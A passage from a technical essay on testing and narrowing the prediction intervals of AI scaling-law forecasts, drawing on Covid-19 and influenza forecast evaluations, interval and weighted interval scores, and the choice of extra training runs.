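| Last 12 months only | 0.135 | 8.8 times |

None of the three reaches 0.156, and the closest has an error band nearly nine times as wide as the full fit's. At OpenAI's pace of release, it would also be based on three or four models. The forecaster loses this precision every year, including years without a break in the trend. Halving the window multiplies the slope's standard error by 2.8, because it leaves half as many points over half the distance. Moderate down-weighting protects against slow drift with little loss of precision, but it is a poor response to a sudden change.

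### Interventions and variants

Epidemiologists use different tools for a break in a trend depending on whether they know its date. An intervention such as a lockdown has a known date, so the modeller doesn't have to search for the break and risk false alarms, but still has to estimate the new slope from the few days of data that follow. The equivalent in AI would be an announced limit on training, or the removal of one. A forecaster can give separate forecasts with and without the limit, each with its own interval, instead of widening a single interval to cover both.

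A new variant of a virus can be hard to detect at first from total cases alone. Suppose the old variant causes 1,000 cases a day and is declining by 3 per cent a day, while a new one causes 10 and is growing by 7 per cent. Total daily cases keep falling for about 38 days, by which time the new variant accounts for 30 per cent of them. Genetic sequencing can show its share rising weeks before total cases start to rise.

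Epoch's separate line for reasoning models works similarly. A forecaster who had tracked those models separately in late 2024 could have seen their faster growth before the combined trend clearly bent. But each separate line has fewer points, so its slope is less certain, and the forecaster has to recognise which new models belong on a separate line.

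## Testing the intervals and choosing the runs that narrow them

A forecaster can check whether a method's intervals are wide enough by using the method to predict results that already exist. Epidemiologists have done this with millions of Covid-19 forecasts. Scaling-law researchers usually report how far their predictions missed, which doesn't show whether the stated range was wide enough. If the intervals are sound but too wide to be useful, the forecaster can use the variance formula to find which extra training run would narrow them most.

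### A rolling hold-out test

1. Pick a cut-off in compute and hide every run above it.
2. Using only the remaining runs, choose the curve and any priors, and decide which outliers to drop.
3. Write down a forecast and a prediction interval for each hidden run.
4. Reveal the hidden runs. Record whether each loss fell inside its interval, and how many decades the run lies above the cut-off.
5. Move the cut-off and repeat.
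6. Work out the share of hits separately for each distance.

The second step is the easiest to get wrong, because an analyst who has already seen the largest runs will tend to choose a curve that fits those runs. The test also requires prediction intervals, because confidence intervals for the curve leave out the noise in each hidden run.

In the ten-run design used earlier, evenly spaced from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOPs, a cut-off at 10²⁰ leaves seven runs to fit and three to predict, the furthest of them one decade past the cut-off. A cut-off at 10¹⁹ allows tests over two decades but leaves only four runs to fit a curve with three constants. A laboratory planning a run at 10²³, two decades past its largest, therefore can't properly test its method at that distance. It can only check whether coverage is already falling over shorter distances.

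With trends over calendar time, forecasters can hide the latest releases, or publish a forecast and wait. (The S-curve for time horizons failed the second kind of test within weeks.)

### Coverage, the log score and the weighted interval score

Coverage, the share of later results that fall inside the stated intervals, takes many tests to measure. Correct 95 per cent intervals have a 36 per cent chance of containing all of 20 independent results, and intervals with a true coverage of only 80 per cent have a 7 per cent chance of containing at least 19. With 100 tests, the standard error of a coverage near 95 per cent is about 2 percentage points.

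Coverage alone also rewards vagueness, because an interval from 0 to 100 nats would never miss. A forecaster could even get exactly 95 per cent coverage by giving that interval for 19 forecasts out of 20 and an impossible one for the twentieth. A useful score therefore has to penalise wide intervals.

The log score is the log of the probability density that a forecast gave to the actual result (called the log-likelihood in the earlier comparison of Bayesian forecasts). Higher scores are better. A very wide forecast spreads its probability thinly, so it scores poorly even when it is right. For a normal forecast with standard deviation σ, the score is −ln(σ√(2π)) − z²/2, where z is the forecast's error in standard deviations.

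Many forecasters publish only a few intervals and no full distribution. For that case, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, recommend scores built from the interval score:

IS = width + (2/α) × (distance by which the result fell outside)

Here α is the share of results that should fall outside the interval. For a 95 per cent interval it is 0.05, so the penalty is 40 for each unit by which a result misses the interval. Raising the upper end by 0.01 always adds 0.01 to the width, but reduces the penalty by 0.40 when the result lies above the interval. These effects cancel on average if results lie above the interval one time in 40, or 2.5 per cent of the time, which is the correct share for the upper tail. A forecaster therefore gets the best average score by stating the interval they actually believe.

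The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K intervals with the median forecast m. For a result y,

WIS = (½|y − m| + Σ(αₖ/2)·ISₖ)/(K + ½)

Lower is better, and the units are those of the data. With no intervals at all, the WIS is simply the absolute error.

Suppose three forecasters all predict a loss of 2.60, with different standard deviations, and the actual loss is 2.65.

| Standard deviation | 50% interval | 95% interval | Log score | 95% interval score | WIS |
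|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.593–2.607 | 2.58–2.62 | −8.8 | 1.24 | 0.041 |
| 0.03 | 2.58–2.62 | 2.54–2.66 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.027 |
| 0.30 | 2.40–2.80 | 2.01–3.19 | 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.062 |

For the middle forecast, the median is off by 0.05, and half of that, 0.025, counts towards the total. The 50 per cent interval is 0.04 wide and misses the outcome by 0.03. The miss is multiplied by four, so the interval's score is 0.04 + 4 × 0.03 = 0.16, and a quarter of that, 0.04, is added. The 95 per cent interval adds 0.025 × 0.12 = 0.003. The total is 0.068, and dividing by 2.5 gives 0.027.

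The middle and wide forecasts both contain the result, so coverage doesn't distinguish them, but the middle one has much better scores. The narrow forecast has the worst log score because the result was five standard deviations away. It missed by only 0.05, though, so the wide forecast has the worst WIS.

Bracher and colleagues give a similar example with hospital beds. One forecast has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, another has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27, and the hospital turns out to need 190 beds. The first has a slightly better log score (−9.37 against −9.69) because it is more spread out. The second has a better WIS (88.9 against 105.3 in the paper's 2022 *Correction*) and would have left the hospital less short of beds. Bracher and colleagues suggest that the log score may suit cases where a single badly misguided forecast has severe consequences. A laboratory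 about to spend most of its budget on one run is arguably in that position.

Epidemic software now includes such checks. Chowell and colleagues' toolbox, also described in *GrowthPredict*, calculates coverage and the WIS once later data arrive.

### What the Covid-19 forecasts showed

In April 2020, the CDC and a group at the University of Massachusetts set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts every week before anyone knew the outcomes. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths in the United States over 79 weeks. For half of the models, the 95 per cent intervals contained fewer than about 79 per cent of the outcomes, and the worst model's intervals contained 31 per cent. The Hub also combined the submitted forecasts into an ensemble, whose 95 per cent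 intervals contained 90 per cent of the outcomes.

A baseline that repeated the latest weekly count, with a range based on past changes, produced intervals that contained 88 per cent of outcomes. Only three models, including the ensemble, did better. But the baseline's intervals were not very informative, and the ensemble's WIS was 39 per cent lower.

The two best single models came close to the ensemble, with a WIS 37 and 36 per cent below the baseline's, but nobody could have known in April 2020 which models those would be. The ensemble's main advantage was consistency. It made the best forecast less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than 75 per cent of the time and was the only model to beat the baseline in every location.

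Forecasts of deaths four weeks ahead had about 76 per cent more error than forecasts one week ahead. But coverage hardly changed over that range for most models, so their intervals must have widened roughly in proportion to the errors.

Forecasts of cases did much worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that coverage was below the stated level for most teams and lower four weeks ahead than one week ahead. Coverage fell below 50 per cent as cases grew in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. Only one team's 95 per cent intervals contained at least 90 per cent of outcomes at national, state and county level, and that may be partly because the team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave.

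European results were similar. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, scored a year of forecasts for 32 countries. The ensemble's 95 per cent intervals for deaths contained about the right share of outcomes at every horizon up to four weeks. Its intervals for cases also had the right coverage at one week, but were increasingly too narrow at longer horizons. The ensemble's scores were better than 91 per cent of the single models' scores for deaths and 83 per cent of those for cases.

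The intervals in influenza forecasts also contained fewer outcomes at longer horizons. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that in the first season, the ensemble's 95 per cent intervals for US hospital admissions contained 90 per cent of outcomes one week ahead and 84 per cent four weeks ahead. In the second season, they contained 86 and 78 per cent.

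Forecasts based on human judgement were also overconfident. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, 90 per cent intervals for cases contained only 62 to 69 per cent of outcomes, whether they came from people, from a method that combined people's estimates with a model, or from the Hub's ensemble. All three sets of forecasts overshot the July 2021 peak.

Deaths were probably easier to forecast than cases because reported cases gave a few weeks' warning of deaths, and cases had no comparable early signal. The early losses in a large training run can similarly help predict its final loss.

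Intervals can have good average coverage and still fail when a trend changes. If they contain 98 per cent of outcomes in nine weeks out of ten, but only 40 per cent in the tenth, when the trend is changing, their average coverage is still about 92 per cent. Good average coverage over a smooth stretch of AI progress is therefore weak evidence of how the intervals would perform when the trend breaks.

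In the European data, an ensemble that averaged the models' quantiles had 1.81 times the baseline's error when forecasting deaths one week ahead, because a few models gave wild forecasts. Taking the median instead reduced the error to 0.61 times the baseline's. An analyst combining scaling curves from several families can also take the median, so that one failed fit doesn't ruin the forecast, but this needs at least three curves.

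All these projects recorded forecasts before the outcomes. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* went further and filed its evaluation rules four days before the first forecasts. It too found that intervals tended to be too narrow. A laboratory could easily file its own evaluation rules before a large training run.

### How well small runs predict large ones

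Choshen and colleagues assembled the largest comparable collection for scaling laws, with 485 language models from more than 40 families. They fitted over 1,000 scaling laws to it, usually leaving out the largest models in each family and predicting their loss. Their best predictions were typically off by about 4 per cent. Assuming that the large model would be no better than the best small one gave an average error of 18 per cent, so the laws were clearly useful.

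In the worked example, the loss at 10²³ FLOPs is 2.43, so a 4 per cent error is 0.10 nats, about as much as a four- or fivefold change in compute would produce. Part of the error comes from noise, since retraining the same model from a different random start can change its loss by up to 3.5 per cent. Errors can be smaller in more tightly controlled experiments, as they were for *Skaling*'s formula on one of its grids.

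Error also tended to be larger for longer extrapolations. In one test, Choshen and colleagues borrowed part of the scaling law from other models and predicted the loss of OPT-175B, which has 175 billion parameters. The error was 37 per cent when they extrapolated from 8.7 billion parameters, 25 per cent from 13 billion and 15 per cent from 30 billion. But predictions for the Pythia family were still reliable for a model 34 times larger than any in the fit.

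These errors come from single-number forecasts, which have no intervals, so they can't show coverage. Researchers seem to measure coverage very rarely for scaling laws. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* reports that its network's 80 per cent ranges held 77.6 per cent of outcomes, but that network forecasts runs already under way. Lee and colleagues report calibration error as a squared gap, which doesn't show whether the intervals were too narrow or too wide. They also repeated their test with different amounts of each curve hidden, and their network had a higher log score than the other Bayesian methods every time. That is close to a rolling test, but the log score doesn't show how often a 95 per cent interval held the result.

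A large benchmark can also contain less evidence than its size suggests. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' 72 image-classification curves come from only six models, each tested on four datasets with 5, 10 or 25 examples per class. An unlucky training run could affect all 12 of a model's curves. If the forecast errors for each model's curves have a correlation of 0.5, the 72 curves provide about as much evidence as 11 independent ones, and the standard error of a measured coverage of 95 per cent rises from 2.6 to about 6.6 percentage points.

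Moving the cut-off along one curve creates the same problem, because successive tests share most of their runs. The safe approach is to resample whole model families when computing an error bar for coverage.

### Which run to add

The variance formula for a straight line also gives the value of an extra run. With the loss floor known, adding a run at x₀ reduces the variance of the forecast at x* by σ²c²/(1 + h), where

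c = 1/n + (x* − x̄)(x₀ − x̄)/Sxx and h = 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx

In the ten-run design, with a target of 10²³ FLOPs, c is zero at about 10^19.2, so an extra run there would not improve the forecast. A second run at either end of the range raises Sxx from 9.2 to 11.2, but one at the top helps more because it also moves the centre of the data towards the target. A second run at 10²¹ improves the forecast as much when it replaces the run at 10^19.3 as when it is added to all ten. Adding a run at 10²² to the original ten raises Sxx to 14.8.

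Large runs cost far more, however. This table shows how much different additions would reduce the standard error of the forecast at 10²³ FLOPs.

| Runs added | Extra compute (FLOPs) | Reduction, floor known | Reduction, floor estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ | 6% | 5% |
| Ten at 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 19% | 13% |
| A thousand at 10¹⁸ | 10²¹ | 26% | 15% |
| One at 10²¹ | 10²¹ | 12% | 14% |
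| Ten at 10²¹ | 10²² | 46% | 34% |
| One at 10²² | 10²² | 25% | 62% |

If the floor is known, many smaller runs narrow the intervals more than one large run that uses the same total compute. Ten tiny runs provide most of the narrowing that a thousand would, with a hundredth of the compute.

Estimating the floor reverses the comparison at the top of the range. One run at 10²² cuts the standard error by 62 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for ten runs at 10²¹, because the larger run shows how far the curve has begun to flatten. It shrinks the 95 per cent band from ±0.20 to about ±0.08 nats. These figures are approximate because they come from the delta method. The run at 10²² uses about five times as much compute as the ten original runs combined, but only a tenth as much as the planned run.

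The calculation also assumes that the smallest runs lie on the same curve and have the same noise as the rest. These runs are the most likely to be badly tuned or still near the guessing level, so the case for adding hundreds of them is weaker than it looks in the table.

### Repeated seeds and a hidden bend

A seed is the number that sets a training run's random choices, such as the model's starting weights. Training the same model with several seeds and averaging the losses reduces noise, but doesn't show whether the curve bends between or beyond the scales tested.

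In the earlier example of a missing loss floor, a pure power law fitted to runs at x = 1 and x = 10 predicted a loss of 1.82 at x = 100, but the true loss was 2.04. With one seed at each scale and noise of 0.03 nats, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that prediction is about ±0.10. With 25 seeds at each scale, it is ±0.02. Both intervals miss the true loss, and the extra seeds make the wrong prediction look far more certain. A single run at a third scale would do more to expose the mistake than the extra seeds do.

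Repeated runs measure the noise, which an analyst needs to know to tell a real bend in the curve from a chance deviation. Zhao and Ren therefore recommend both repeating runs with different seeds and holding out some scales, to test whether a curve predicts beyond the runs used to fit it.

When the budget is limited, Choshen and colleagues advise training models of more sizes instead of repeating the same ones, since each new size also comes with a new seed. They consider five models a safe minimum. They found that adding a larger model sometimes made the forecast worse. One Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters had an unusual loss, and checking the fit by leaving out models in turn did not detect this. In the ten-run design, the largest run has a weight of 0.67 in the forecast at 10²³, so a 3 per cent error in its reducible loss shifts the forecast by 2 per cent. A second run of nearly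 the same size would help protect the forecast against such an error.

Averaging can also change what the curve describes. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* trains every model five times and calculates the loss from the average of their predictions. For most common losses, the averaged prediction scores better than a typical single model, so the fitted law describes a group of five models and may underestimate the loss of a single one.

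### Choosing runs one at a time

A laboratory can choose its runs in sequence instead of fixing them all in advance, and Lee and colleagues tested a simple way to do this. They started with four points on each curve, then repeatedly revealed the point where the model's forecast was least certain. After each addition, they measured how much probability the model assigned to the points still hidden. Their network did much better overall than the MCMC fits and kept improving as it received more points.

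This shows that the network's uncertainty is useful for choosing data, but the experiment did not account for the cost of each run. The least certain point is often the largest and most expensive run. The score also averaged over all the hidden points, whereas a laboratory usually cares about one target.

*Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) addresses both problems. Its method chooses runs one at a time within a compute budget. It aims to forecast accurately in the target region rather than to estimate the constants precisely, since errors in the constants can partly cancel in the forecast. The method came close to the best available extrapolation using a small fraction of the original experiments' compute.

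*Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) combines choosing runs with searching for good training settings. Its method starts with runs that use little compute and gradually allows ones that use more, while a second model predicts the losses of settings nobody has tried. The method can save a lot of compute, but the predicted losses are not new evidence, and counting them as runs when calculating an interval would make it too narrow.

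*Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) estimates a scaling law for small language models between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOPs, and notes that the law's form can vary with the compute range and with which training curves the analyst includes.

Any method that picks runs using the current curve ignores whatever that curve leaves out. If the formula has no break, the method won't pick runs to detect one, so it makes sense to reserve part of the budget for runs at scales spread across the range. Before each new run, the laboratory should also record a prediction interval for the result, so that it can test the interval before adding the result to the fit.
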